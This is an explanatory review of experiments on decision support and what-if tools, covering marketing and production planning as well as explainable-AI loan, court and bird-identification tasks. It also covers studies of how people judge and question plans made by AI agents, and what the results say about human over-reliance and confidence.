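*The impact of the quality of a marketing decision support system* (van Bruggen, Smidts and Wierenga, 1996) is the clearest test of whether a model's quality matters. In the study, 120 students each managed a company in a marketing game for four periods. The students decided on prices, production, advertising and sales staff for two brands of an electronic product. Their four competitors followed programmed strategies, so everyone faced the same market.

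A third of the students had no special tool. The others could enter as many marketing plans as they liked and see forecasts of sales and profit. The forecasts were off by an average of 23% for some of these students, which is typical of common forecasting methods, and by 3% for the rest. Half of the students in each group worked under time pressure. The table gives their average market share and their confidence, measured with statements such as "I have a great deal of confidence in the decisions I made".

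| | No tool | 23% error | 3% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market share, ample time | 19.0% | 21.3% | 26.0% |
| Market share, time pressure | 17.9% | 20.4% | 21.6% |
| Confidence, ample time | 2.23 | 2.02 | 2.06 |
| Confidence, time pressure | 2.01 | 1.84 | 1.88 |

The less accurate tool improved market share significantly, and the accurate tool improved it further. Neither tool made students significantly more confident. Students without a tool were slightly more confident on average, but this difference could be due to chance. A what-if tool can therefore improve decisions without creating an illusion of control.

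Forecasts that are wrong by 23% can still be useful because a planner mainly needs to know which plan is better. A tool that overestimates every plan's sales by 23% still ranks the plans correctly. The error in the lamp seller's spreadsheet was more harmful because it made a bad price look better than the current one.

Students with a tool may have done better than those without one partly because they had extra information, since the tools included a database and graphs as well as forecasts. The two tools differed only in accuracy, so this does not affect the comparison between them.

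Van Bruggen and colleagues concluded that better forecasts helped both with and without time pressure, but their evidence is weaker for students under pressure. The more accurate tool's advantage over the less accurate one was 4.7 percentage points with ample time and 1.2 under pressure, and the smaller advantage could easily be due to chance. The difference between the two advantages was not significant either, so the experiment does not establish whether people under time pressure benefit from a more accurate model.

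Students rated the two tools about equally useful, but those with accurate forecasts used theirs more. By the fourth period, students with ample time tried an average of 25.8 plans if they had the accurate forecasts and 18.6 if they had the less accurate ones. Under time pressure, the averages were 14.0 and 9.0. Students with accurate forecasts may have learned from their results that the forecasts were worth consulting, but they had no other tool to compare them with when they answered the questionnaire. A company may learn more from how often people return to a tool than from how they rate it.

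In the marketing experiment, students with the accurate what-if tool outperformed those without one by a little over one standard deviation. What-if analysis showed no clear benefit in production planning, even though the tool there calculated costs exactly, so accuracy alone cannot explain the difference. The planners' short horizon or choice of plans may be part of the reason, but the marketing experiment was also much better at detecting a gain.

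### Summaries and free exploration

People may also decide better when software prepares information for them instead of letting them explore it. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Information Overload in a Production Environment* (Chervany and Dickson, 1974), 22 graduate business students spent a weekend planning production in a computer simulation. Some received the data in standard reports, while others received the same data summarised with simple statistics, such as an average in place of a long list of figures.

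The students with summaries took longer and made better decisions, but they were less confident in them. This is almost the reverse of an illusion of control. It also goes against the idea that people become surer of a decision just by spending more time on it.

The summaries may have made uncertainty easier to see, in which case the students' lower confidence would be a sign of better understanding. A planner who reads that demand averages 3,400 units and usually varies by 300 immediately has a reason to doubt any forecast, while a planner with a page of monthly figures has to notice the variation. Or the students may have felt uneasy because they could not see the details behind the statistics, and their lower confidence might just reflect a dislike of the format.

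This experiment didn't include a what-if tool, so it shows only that a static summary can be better than raw data. A summary can also omit a crucial detail that a person exploring the data freely might find. With about 11 students in each group, the researchers could reliably detect only very large effects. Researchers could compare summaries with what-if tools directly by giving some people a summary, others a what-if tool and others both, then measuring all three groups' decisions and confidence in the same way.

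### Guided use of a model

Software can also guide people through a model, instead of giving them a fixed summary or leaving them to explore freely. *A Study of User Interface Aids for Model-Oriented Decision Support Systems* (Dos Santos and Bariff, 1988) tested this with 46 business students who used a model to form a strategy. The system guided some students through a more structured procedure, while others decided for themselves how to work with the model. The guided students performed significantly better, contrary to the common belief that people do better with more flexible software.

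In a guided session, the lamp seller might change the price first, then the cost of a lamp, and then the number of sales lost per dollar, which the seller had previously left unchanged. This only illustrates how guidance could help, since the students worked on a different problem.

Dos Santos and Bariff also varied how the software displayed results. Students did better when they saw changes instead of total outcomes. In the lamp example, the software would show that a price of $24 adds $800 to profit, instead of showing a profit of $4,800 and leaving the seller to compare it with $4,000. The experiment also compared full reports with reports of exceptions only, but the researchers did not list an improvement from either. If they divided the students equally for each comparison, they had 23 in each group. Small experiments tend to overestimate the effects they detect, so the true benefits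 may be smaller.

Huguenard and Ballou (2001), in *You May Feel Better Off Than You Are*, compared guidance with feedback. In their simulation, 123 students had 15 minutes to assign 1,008 trays of mail to five sorting machines before delivery deadlines. All had learned a rule for choosing which mail to sort next. For one group, the software highlighted the mail that the rule recommended. Another group saw a percentage after each choice, showing how well the choice matched the rule. Every student also saw how many trays had missed their deadlines.

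| | Trays that missed the deadline | Satisfaction with the system, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance before each choice | 72.6 | 5.25 |
| Score after each choice | 98.9 | 5.08 |
| Neither | 98.4 | 4.48 |

Guidance reduced the number of late trays by about a quarter. Scores did not reduce it, yet students who received them were almost as satisfied as those with guidance. Students could see from a score of 60% that a choice was poor, but only when it was too late to change it, and the scores gave them more to read in a timed task. Huguenard and Ballou suggest that the scores may have made students feel more involved, which would resemble the explanation for managers' faith in what-if tools. But they did not measure involvement, and the students may simply have liked getting more information about their work.

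Free exploration can do harm when patterns are hard to find. In a 1996 experiment by Hoch and Schkade, summarised by Lilien and colleagues, people forecast companies' credit ratings. Some could look up similar past cases in a database, some had a statistical model, some had both, and some had neither. When ratings were difficult to predict, people with only the database did significantly worse than people with only the model or with neither. People with both did best. Past cases may have misled people who had no model for weighting each fact.

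### When decision support helps

In *Evidence and principles of functional and dysfunctional DSS*, Kottemann and Remus (1987) reviewed the experiments of their time and concluded that decision support had improved decisions in "disappointingly few cases". They offered three kinds of explanation: methods that are best in theory may not be robust in practice, people's decision making varies and is easily influenced, and organisations do not make decisions in the orderly way that designers assume.

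The review by Sharda and colleagues a year later gives a more favourable impression. According to Lilien and colleagues, it covered eleven studies, of which six found better performance with decision support, four found no difference and one found worse performance. The two reviews may have included different studies, but even the same results can look good or bad depending on how the reader counts the four that found no difference. If a system always helped, and each study had an even chance of detecting the benefit, five or six of the eleven would find an improvement and the rest would find no difference. Only the study that found worse performance would be hard to explain, which suggests that the effect of decision support depends on the conditions in which it is used.

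Researchers varied some of the possible conditions directly, but others emerge only from comparing experiments that differed in several ways.

| Condition | Did an experiment vary it separately? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model | Yes: van Bruggen and colleagues | Better decisions, no more confidence |
| Guidance in using the system | Yes: Dos Santos and Bariff; Huguenard and Ballou | Better performance in both |
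| Scores for following a rule | Yes: Huguenard and Ballou | More satisfaction, no better performance |
| Display of changes instead of totals | Yes: Dos Santos and Bariff | Better performance |
| Expected profit of each plan | No: the two cases of Lilien and colleagues also differed in other ways | Better decisions in both, more satisfaction only where students saw the profit |
| Delayed effects of a decision | No: Chakravarti and colleagues and McIntyre used different models | Harm with delayed effects, gains without them |

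The effect of feedback depends on the information it contains. The mail sorters learned how closely they had followed a rule and did no better. In the 1995 production-planning experiment, people improved after learning how much better a decision rule would have performed overall. Seeing that another method works better gives people a reason to change their own, whereas a low score for each choice only encourages them to try harder with the same one.

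None of these experiments varied accuracy and guidance together, although the value of guidance probably depends on accuracy. The mail sorters benefited because the highlighted choice was usually a good one. If the rule had been poor, the same highlighting would have led them to poor choices more consistently than if they had decided for themselves. Guided users may also have fewer chances to discover that a model is wrong, unless the guidance includes changing the model's assumptions.

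## Loan decisions with an AI that answers what-if questions

People can also use what-if questions to examine a decision that an AI system has recommended. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) asked 306 people to judge loan applications with advice from an AI, and gave most of them a what-if tool and four other ways to explore that advice. XAI, or explainable AI, is the field that develops methods for showing how AI systems reach their answers. People with these tools accepted more of the AI's advice, including its mistakes, and were not significantly more accurate.

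### The loan task

Participants judged whether each of ten applicants was creditworthy, using eleven facts such as income, the size of the loan and whether the applicant had a credit history. They first decided alone, then saw the AI's recommendation and could change their answer. Each time they rated their confidence and named the three facts that had influenced them most. They earned £4, plus 5 pence for each correct decision.

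He and colleagues chose the ten applicants so that the AI, a statistical model, was right about seven of them. In a pilot study, 20 people without advice were right about 60% of the time. The AI was therefore better than most people would be alone, but anyone who always followed it would make three mistakes.

Everyone saw the AI's recommendations. The participants formed five groups of about 61, which differed in what else they had:

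- Advice only: no explanations.
- Dashboard: a screen with a tab for each kind of explanation.
- Scripted assistant: a chat in which people picked questions from menus.
- Reflective assistant: the same chat, with added messages comparing the AI's reasons with the facts that the person had named when deciding alone.
- GPT-4 assistant: a chat in which people could type any question, and the language model GPT-4 chose suitable explanations and put them into words.

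The researchers added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up they had not preregistered, so comparisons with it are more tentative than the others.

### Five kinds of explanation

All four groups with explanations had the same five methods:

- A partial dependence plot showed how the AI's answers change in general as one fact, such as income, varies.
- SHAP, which divides a prediction among the facts behind it, showed how strongly each fact counted for or against the applicant.
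- MACE described the smallest change to the applicant's profile that would reverse the AI's answer.
- The what-if tool gave the AI's answer for any profile the user entered.
- A decision tree showed a series of steps that led to the answer.

MACE produces a counterfactual explanation. According to *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), an algorithm finds one by searching for a case that is close to the real one but receives a different answer. With the what-if tool, the user decides what to change and may never find a change that would alter the answer.

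Suppose an AI gives a loan applicant 60 points for having a credit history and one point for every $100 of monthly income, and subtracts one point for every $2,000 of the loan. It recommends approval at 50 points or more. An applicant who earns $4,000 a month, wants $40,000 and has no credit history gets 20 points. The user tries three changes, one at a time, and sees only the recommendations.

| Change to the profile | Points (hidden) | AI's recommendation |
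|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | Refuse |
| Income of $5,000 | 30 | Refuse |
| Loan of $20,000 | 30 | Refuse |
| Has a credit history | 80 | Approve |

The user learns that the AI relies heavily on credit history, but not whether it should. The applicant may have a secure job and never have borrowed. This what-if tool only produces another recommendation from the same AI, whereas the tool in the production-planning experiments calculated a plan's true cost.

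People can become better at predicting an AI's decisions without becoming better at the task themselves. In *Features of Explainability* (2022), counterfactual explanations helped people predict an AI system's decisions, but the article cites several studies in which such explanations did not improve people's own performance.

Changing one fact at a time can also produce unrealistic cases. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) recommends what-if tools for comparing treatments, but warns designers that some facts vary together, as heart rate and blood pressure often do. Someone who doubles an applicant's income and changes nothing else may be describing a kind of person who is rare in the AI's training data, and the answer may be a poor guide to real applicants.

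### Accuracy and over-reliance

The table shows how long each group took, how accurate its final decisions were and how often it accepted the AI's advice.

| | Minutes | Correct decisions | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 22 | 62% | 76% | 70% |
| Dashboard | 34 | 65% | 86% | 85% |
| Scripted assistant | 52 | 67% | 90% | 87% |
| Reflective assistant | 45 | 64% | 85% | 85% |
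| GPT-4 assistant | 62 | 63% | 87% | 93% |

The last two columns are calculations from averages that He and colleagues published. Participants had only two possible answers, and the AI was wrong about exactly three of the ten applicants, so a group's accuracy and its overall agreement with the AI determine how often it accepted wrong advice:

wrong advice accepted = 0.5 + (agreement − accuracy) / 0.6

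The GPT-4 group agreed with the AI 89% of the time and was right 63% of the time. These figures give 93%, which could be off by about two percentage points because the published averages are rounded.

The differences in accuracy were not significant, and every group scored below the AI's 70%. People with explanations accepted more of both the good and the bad advice. Compared with people who saw only the advice, the GPT-4 group gained about 0.8 correct decisions by accepting more good advice and lost 0.7 by accepting more bad advice, so their accuracy was about the same. They also took almost three times as long, although they probably spent some of that time waiting for replies.

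People who saw only the advice accepted 76% of the good recommendations and 70% of the bad ones, so they were poor at telling the two apart. None of the explanation tools widened that gap. Small differences in the gap mean little because only three recommendations were wrong, but the figures don't suggest that the tools helped people find the AI's errors.

Some people who accepted wrong advice had already made the same mistake on their own, so accepting it was not always a result of trusting the AI. The researchers therefore looked separately at cases where the person and the AI had disagreed at first.

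| | Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | Gave up a wrong answer when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 57% | 35% |
| Dashboard | 29% | 50% |
| Scripted assistant | 23% | 60% |
| Reflective assistant | 26% | 52% |
| GPT-4 assistant | 11% | 48% |

All four groups with explanations were significantly more likely than the advice-only group to abandon a right answer, and the GPT-4 group was also significantly more likely than the dashboard group. Only the scripted assistant made people significantly more likely to correct their own mistakes. The percentages for keeping a right answer are based on at most three applicants per person, but the fall from 57% to 11% is too large to dismiss for that reason.

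The effect of greater acceptance on accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. If people accepted right and wrong advice at the same rates as in the study, but the AI was right 90% of the time, the GPT-4 group would make 79% of its decisions correctly and the advice-only group 71%. If the AI was right only half the time, the figures would be 47% and 53%. The researchers happened to choose a level of accuracy at which the benefits and harms of greater acceptance almost cancel out. A bank that employs people specifically to catch the AI's mistakes would still be worse off with the GPT-4 assistant, because its staff would catch fewer of those mistakes.

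### Understanding, trust and confidence

He and colleagues measured understanding by asking participants to rate how well they understood the AI and the facts it relied on, and by comparing the three facts each participant considered most important with the ranking from SHAP. The ratings did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the two scripted chats. The GPT-4 group's choices matched the SHAP ranking significantly less well than those of the other groups with explanations.

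Three questionnaires measured trust. The groups differed only on the one about whether the AI was understandable and predictable, where people with the dashboard or a scripted chat gave higher scores than people with advice only. The dashboard and the scripted chats did not differ significantly on any of these measures, although according to the article's abstract, a conversational interface can bring better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard. The results did not support three of the study's four hypotheses and only partly supported the fourth, which was about trust.

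People were generally more confident after seeing the AI's advice. People with explanations abandoned far more correct answers than people without them, but average confidence did not differ significantly between the two groups, as in the cash-management and marketing experiments.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

To explain the over-reliance, He and colleagues suggest that the tools created an illusion of explanatory depth, the belief that one understands a mechanism better than one does. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil introduced the term in 2002, after finding that people rated their understanding of everyday devices lower once they had tried to explain how the devices worked.

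The illusion of control is an excessive expectation of success, whereas the illusion of explanatory depth is an overestimate of how well one understands something. A loan officer could think "now I see why the AI refused her" without feeling any control over whether she would have repaid. The illusion of control is also supposed to come from active involvement, such as asking what-if questions, while a clear static summary could be enough to give the officer an illusion of explanatory depth.

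Learning how their decisions turned out would correct people who expect too much success, but those who overrate their understanding of an AI need different evidence. They could try to predict its answers for several new applicants and then check how many predictions were right.

The evidence that this illusion caused the over-reliance is mixed. Participants who thought they better understood how the AI used the facts were less likely to keep a right answer when the AI was wrong, with a correlation of −0.29. But objectively measured understanding had almost the same correlation, −0.30. If people gave up right answers because they overestimated their understanding, those who understood more should have been at least somewhat less likely to do so.

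The objective measure of understanding may partly explain the result. Someone who adopts the AI's answer will probably also name the facts the AI relied on, and so score well just by agreeing with it. A better test would measure how much people overrate their own understanding, for example by having them predict the AI's answers. It would then check whether those who overrate it most also accept the most wrong advice.

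The GPT-4 group is also hard to explain in this way. Its members accepted the most bad advice, but tended to trust the AI slightly less than the other groups with explanations did. They understood the AI's reasons poorly, but they were under an illusion only if they thought they understood them well.

They may instead have found GPT-4's wording persuasive. Some also asked for its opinion, with questions such as "Do you think the loan application is creditworthy?" A reply that agreed with the recommendation could easily have seemed like a second opinion, even if GPT-4 was only restating explanations of that recommendation.

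### What-if was one of five methods

The experiment cannot isolate the what-if tool's effect, because every group with explanations had all five methods. The logs give only a rough idea of it. The GPT-4 group used the what-if tool, SHAP and MACE significantly more than the groups with scripted chats did. The scripted groups used partial dependence plots more, about 14 times per person compared with 3.6 in the GPT-4 group. This may be because the scripted menus always listed the questions in the same order, while the GPT-4 assistant suggested them in random order.

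The people who over-relied most were therefore among the heavier users of what-if questions, but they also used other methods more and read GPT-4's explanations. They sent 1,946 messages, or about three per applicant, and around 40% were based on questions the assistant had suggested. To isolate the effect of what-if analysis, a researcher would have to give some participants only the what-if tool and others only a static explanation of the same advice.

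The choice of applicants may also have made the what-if tool less useful. The AI was highly confident in two of its three wrong recommendations. When an AI is very confident, most small changes to a profile will not alter its answer, as with the invented applicant who had 20 points when she needed 50. A user who keeps getting the same answer after several changes may conclude that the recommendation is sound, even if it is wrong.

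### Interactive and static explanations of court cases

An earlier and much larger experiment came closer to isolating what-if analysis. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) compared static and interactive explanations in three tasks. In two of them, participants used court records to predict whether defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release or reoffend within two years. In the third, they guessed people's professions from short biographies.

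The static version coloured the facts or words that counted for and against the AI's prediction. The interactive version also let people change a defendant's age, previous arrests and other facts, or delete words from a biography, and see the new prediction. It included a table of the weight the AI gave each fact or word, so it offered more information as well as more freedom.

The researchers also created cases in which the AI was likely to do badly. They trained it only on defendants past their mid-twenties and on longer biographies, then included younger defendants and shorter biographies in the tests.

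| Correct predictions | People alone, familiar cases | AI alone, familiar cases | People alone, unfamiliar cases | AI alone, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release before trial | 61% | 68% | 56% | 55% |
| Reoffending | 60% | 66% | 55% | 56% |
| Professions | 64% | 84% | 68% | 77% |

Interactive explanations did not improve accuracy over static ones in any of the three tasks, for familiar or unfamiliar cases. This includes the unfamiliar court cases, where the AI was no better than people working alone and a tool that exposed its weaknesses could have helped. Interactive explanations also did not reduce over-reliance. In the task about release before trial, people who had interactive explanations throughout accepted the most wrong predictions, although not significantly more than people with static explanations.

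With 1,296 participants in each task, Liu and colleagues had a 95% chance of detecting even a small difference between the groups, so their negative result is stronger evidence than the results of the small production-planning experiments.

People who used the interactive version took about 12 minutes, compared with 7 for everyone else. In both court tasks, they were more likely than people with static explanations to say that the AI's help during the task was useful. As with the managers who planned production, people took longer with the tool and thought more highly of it, but their results didn't improve. In the biography task, people found interactive and static explanations about equally useful, perhaps because they already understood the task well enough.

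The interactive version may also have drawn people's attention to the wrong facts. In the task about release before trial, people who had used it were more likely to name age as a main reason and less likely to name previous convictions, which are a better predictor. In the task about reoffending, they were more likely to mention race and sex. The researchers thought interactive explanations might be reinforcing people's biases, but these comparisons were exploratory.

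Some people may not have known what to ask. In a pilot study, the 15 participants either hardly used the tool or used it excessively. One said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do."

### Experts who could redirect the AI

Expertise doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look*, Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024) tested 18 machine-learning experts, mostly graduate students, who had to accept or reject an AI's identification of a bird in a photograph. This task is closer to an approver's job than the loan task is, although it involves a single label rather than a plan with many steps.

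With static explanations, the experts saw five similar photographs and the parts the AI had matched. With interactive explanations, they could also choose which parts of the picture the AI should use and see whether its answer changed. In one example, the AI mistook a cardinal for a summer tanager based on its body, but gave the right answer when the user added the beak.

The experts were right 72.68% of the time with static explanations and 73.57% with interactive ones. When the AI was wrong, they rejected its answer about 60% of the time with either type of explanation. The experiment collected 1,400 decisions in 70 batches of 20. If every batch is treated as independent, the effect of interactive explanations on accuracy could be anywhere from a drop of about 5 percentage points to a gain of about 6. Some experts completed several batches, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

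The results also show how people interpreted the AI's response to their changes.

| AI's first answer | After the user's changes | Correct decisions by the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Same answer | 91% |
| Right | Changed to a wrong answer | 75% |
| Wrong | Same answer | 53% |
| Wrong | Changed to another wrong answer | 62% |
| Wrong | Changed to the right answer | 65% |

When the AI repeated a wrong answer, the experts did little better than chance. They seem to have taken the unchanged answer as a sign that the AI was right, as Nguyen and colleagues also suspected. But those photographs may have been harder to identify, so the table does not prove that the repeated answer misled anyone.

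An unchanged answer was a reasonable sign that the AI was right. If these five categories cover all the interactive decisions, the averages imply that the AI kept about three quarters of its right answers and between 28% and 47% of its wrong ones. Half of its first answers were wrong, so an unchanged answer had a 61% to 72% chance of being right. A user who treats an unchanged answer as confirmation will do better than chance overall, but will miss the errors that the AI makes consistently.

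### Arguments against the advice

More recent experiments have reduced over-reliance by changing what people see rather than by giving them more freedom to explore. The clearest example is *Adjust for Trust* (2025), which tested explanations arguing against the AI's answer. Showing these explanations only when a user's trust was high reduced over-reliance by 10–23% and improved the accuracy of final decisions by 8–20%, depending on the task. Showing them every time was less effective, and in one task it led people with high trust to do worse than if they had seen none. The researchers suggest that people examine such arguments less closely when they always appear.

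A what-if tool could produce arguments against a recommendation too, but only if the user asks the right question. In *Adjust for Trust*, the system supplied the opposing argument and controlled when it appeared. The reflective assistant in the loan experiment was also meant to make people reconsider, but it compared the AI's reasons with the user's own and did not regularly argue against the AI. That could explain why it did not reduce over-reliance.

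Showing the AI's confidence can also help. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people who saw it became better at following the AI's correct advice and ignoring its wrong advice. Written explanations did not significantly help. Showing confidence works only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong, so it would not have exposed the two errors that the AI in the loan experiment made with high confidence.

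Explanations that support the AI's advice have worked less well, even when a capable language model writes them. *From Text to Trust* (2025) found that analyses written by a language model did not significantly change people's accuracy or their reliance on the AI, whether people saw the analyses all at once or one by one. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on the AI's predictions but did not improve people's accuracy or calibration. Fewer people outperformed the AI when the explanations were persuasive.

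People may also do better to look at the evidence than at the AI's account of it. In a fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who made more use of the AI's explanations said they relied on the AI more, while those who used the underlying evidence said they relied on the AI less. These are only correlations, and people who already distrusted the AI may have been more inclined to check the evidence.

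### Learning where a model fails

People can outperform a flawed model when they have a chance to learn its mistakes. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) had 42 people predict hourly bicycle rentals with help from a model deliberately trained on too little data. It predicted, for instance, that more people would cycle in high winds. Participants knew the model was imperfect. They practised on 16 examples, half of which the model predicted badly, and saw the true number of rentals after each. They then made new predictions without feedback.

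The participants' predictions were off by 99 bicycles on average, significantly less than the model's 121. During practice, about half of the participants could question a language-model assistant, while the others had a fixed list of questions and answers.

| | Assistant | Fixed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in bicycles | 101 | 98 |
| Questions about how the model works, correct | 50% | 47% |
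| Questions about where the model fails, correct | 34% | 31% |

None of these differences was significant. Kruschel and colleagues do not expect a much larger sample to change the result, but their figures do not rule out a difference. The assistant could have reduced the average error by about 10 bicycles, almost half of participants' improvement over the model, or increased it by about 15.

Participants in this experiment had two advantages that the loan participants lacked. They saw the true results during practice, and most people know that strong winds discourage cycling. Everyone had both advantages, so the experiment does not show which of these mattered. The researchers plan a larger study that varies the feedback, the graphs and the type of help separately.

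It would also help to separate the effect of a language model's wording from the effect of asking questions. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) describes an assistant that does this. A language model interprets the user's question and chooses which explanation to run, but it is never given the result, which appears in a fixed format, so it cannot add persuasive reasons to the answer. The researchers compared the assistant with a dashboard that offered the same what-if tool and other explanations of a model for diagnosing heart disease. The five participants, all with a background in healthcare, saw advantages in both, but the group was too small to show whether either leads to better decisions.

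## Questioning and approving plans made by AI

A loan recommendation is a single answer, but a plan has many steps and can fail in more ways. A step may be wrong or missing, or whoever carries out the plan may do a sound step badly. Researchers have tested how well people judge an AI agent's plans, and whether people get better plans when they can question the planning software. Most of the people who asked questions were choosing goals for a plan, not approving a finished one.

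### An agent that shows its plan first

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study in which 248 people used an AI agent, a system that can take actions as well as answer questions, for six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and repaying a credit card. The agent used the language model GPT-3.5-turbo and worked in a simulation, so no real money moved. For each task, it wrote a numbered plan and then carried it out one step at a time.

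The participants formed four groups of 60 to 64. One group could control the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. Another could control the execution by approving each action, giving feedback or choosing a different action. A third group could do both, and the last could do neither. Everyone said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome, and later whether they trusted the execution. They earned 5 pence for each good plan and each correct result.

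The researchers chose three tasks where the agent's plan was sound and three where it was flawed. The trust figures in the table were calculated from averages they published.

| Task | Agent's plan | Trusted the plan (no control) | Correct result (no control) | Correct result (control over both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% | 13% |
| Repay a credit card | Flawed | 79% | 78% | 75% |
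| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% | 52% |
| Set alarms | Sound | 94% | 95% | 82% |
| Book flights | Sound | 87% | 98% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% | 22% |

People without control trusted 86% of the flawed plans and 87% of the sound ones, so they could hardly tell them apart. Being able to edit the plans did not necessarily make people examine them closely. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

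### What "calibrated trust" measured

For plans, He and colleagues defined calibrated trust as trusting a plan that deserved 5 out of 5 for quality, or distrusting one that deserved less. This measure uses a yes-or-no answer, whereas the usual measure of calibration uses a degree of certainty. All four groups averaged 50% or 51%. Half of the original plans were flawed, so someone who trusted all of them would also have scored 50%.

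A weakness of this measure is that the researchers asked about the outcome but scored the answers against the quality of the written plan. They counted the credit-card plan as flawed because it lacked a step for looking up the full card number, yet it usually led to the right result. They counted the plan for Japan as sound, but the agent nearly always chose the wrong route. Someone who trusted the credit-card plan and distrusted the Japan plan would have scored zero for both, despite making good predictions about the outcomes.

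People still trusted the plans more than the results justified. Those without control trusted 87% of the plans, but only 54% of the tasks ended correctly.

Participants were better at judging what the agent had done than what it planned to do. In the currency task, the user had asked the agent to buy euros and then sell dollars. The plan put both transactions into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it never sold the dollars. Only 11% of participants distrusted the plan, while 48% distrusted the execution. The plan mentioned both transactions, so the problem was presumably easier to notice once the agent had made only one.

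A similar measure for execution compared people's trust with the actual result. It averaged about 65% in every group, so control did not significantly improve people's judgement of the execution either.

### Editing a plan and questioning it

User control improved results in some tasks and worsened them in others. About 12% of the people who could edit the currency plan got the right result, compared with none of those who could not. In the Japan task, control over execution raised the success rate from about 5% to a little over 20%. But editing reduced success in the alarm task from about 92% to 78%. It also slightly lowered the average quality of the plans, though plans that already had the top rating could not have improved.

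Across all six tasks, between 47% and 56% of results were correct, depending on the group. People with control over both stages did best, but the differences were not significant. The results did not fully support any of the study's four hypotheses, which were that control over each stage would improve both trust and performance.

Letting people edit the plan also made them less confident in the planning, and letting them control the execution made them less confident in the execution. The theory of active involvement predicts the opposite. Participants may have lost confidence because they were looking for errors in the agent's work, whereas the production planners were improving their own plans and could watch the predicted cost fall. The participants may also have doubted their own edits. Their lower confidence did not make them better at recognising bad plans.

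GPT-3.5-turbo was much weaker than the models behind agents in late 2026, so the error rates in the table are out of date. How hard it is for people to find a fault in a well-written plan may have changed less. If faults are now rarer, people may look for them less carefully.

Participants could edit a plan but had no way to question it. A person must already know what is wrong with a plan to repair it by editing, and a mistaken edit may damage a sound plan. Asking a question leaves the plan unchanged and may reveal the fault. For example, if participants had been able to ask questions, they could have asked which transactions would go through under the currency plan as written.

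He and colleagues suggest that the agent could first run the whole plan in a simulation, so people could check the results before deciding whether to intervene. A person who could repeat the simulation under different conditions would have a what-if tool.

### What people ask about a plan

Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, collected 168 questions from 15 people who had seen plans in three scenarios. About 90% of the questions were contrastive, meaning that people asked why the plan did one thing rather than another. The largest category, with 75 questions, was about why the plan included a particular action at all. Another 35 were about why it used one action instead of another, and 17 were about why it left an action out.

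A contrastive question implies a counterfactual query. Suppose a delivery plan uses two trucks and takes four hours, and a manager asks why it needs the second truck. The system that Krarup and colleagues built would add a rule against using that truck, ask the planning software for a new plan, and show the two plans side by side. If the new plan takes six hours, the manager can see that removing the truck adds two hours. In tests on standard planning problems, the extra rule typically added less than four seconds to the planning time.

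Adding a rule can never improve a plan that was already the best possible. If the software always finds the best plan, every question that adds a rule leads to an alternative that is no better, and the original may look more convincing each time. The lamp seller's later trials had the same effect.

Planning software often stops before it finds the best plan, so asking it a question can lead it to a better one. In a test with randomly generated questions, adding one rule led the software to a plan about a third shorter than the original.

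Users of this system can ask about the plan's actions and their timing. The design assumes that the planning model largely matches the user's understanding of the goal, the starting situation and what each action does. In the lamp example, a user could ask "why charge $26 rather than $24?" but not "what if we lose 40 sales per dollar?" An approver may need to ask about the model before asking about the plan. Krarup and colleagues describe a project to automate drilling in which users at first asked mainly about the planning model, to check that it was correct, and asked more about particular actions once they trusted it.

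The researchers also tried the system with users, but this evaluation was largely qualitative and is weak evidence about the quality of people's decisions. Studies of preferences are similarly limited. In *Why Couldn't You do that?* (2019), 39 people chose between explanations of why a suggested plan would not work, and about 95% chose a concise explanation over a longer list of possibilities. However, a short explanation that people like can still leave out something they need.

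### Questions that led to better plans

Eifler, Brandao and colleagues (2022) measured performance directly in *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*. Participants had up to 30 minutes to choose goals for a plan, such as taking a child to music school or delivering one package before another. Each goal was worth a fixed number of points, but no plan could achieve them all. When participants selected some goals, the software either produced a plan that met them or reported that none existed. People with better plans earned a larger bonus.

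Half of the participants could also ask why a plan did not meet a certain goal. The software then listed the goals they would have to give up to meet it. For example, shopping before sports might mean that the child could not go to music school.

A user can learn much more from being told that two goals conflict than from trying one plan. With 15 goals, there are 32,768 possible combinations, and one such conflict rules out a quarter of them because no plan can include both goals.

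The researchers tested this in three settings, with 100 people in each.

| | Family afternoon | Package delivery | Mars rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | 13 | 15 | 14 |
| Conflicts among goals | 25 | 37 | 102 |
| Did people with questions score higher? | Yes, throughout | Yes, significantly from 15 minutes on | Not significantly |
| Helpfulness of the answers, from 1 to 7 | About 6 | About 6 | About 6 |

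People made better plans with what-if questions in two of the three settings, which is stronger evidence for such questions than most of the production-planning experiments provide. In the third, the rover setting, the benefit was not significant, though the questions may still have helped. People rated the answers about equally helpful in all three settings, so their ratings were a poor guide to how much the answers had helped. People who had used the software before seemed to benefit more, but this difference was not significant either.

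People who could ask questions also tended to be more satisfied with their scores, but only one of the four comparisons was significant.

The experiment probably exaggerates the benefit somewhat, because Eifler and colleagues excluded people in the question group who asked nothing. Those people may have been less motivated, and the researchers could not identify similar people in the other group. An earlier paper, *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020), also reported signs that the approach was useful, but described its study as small and preliminary.

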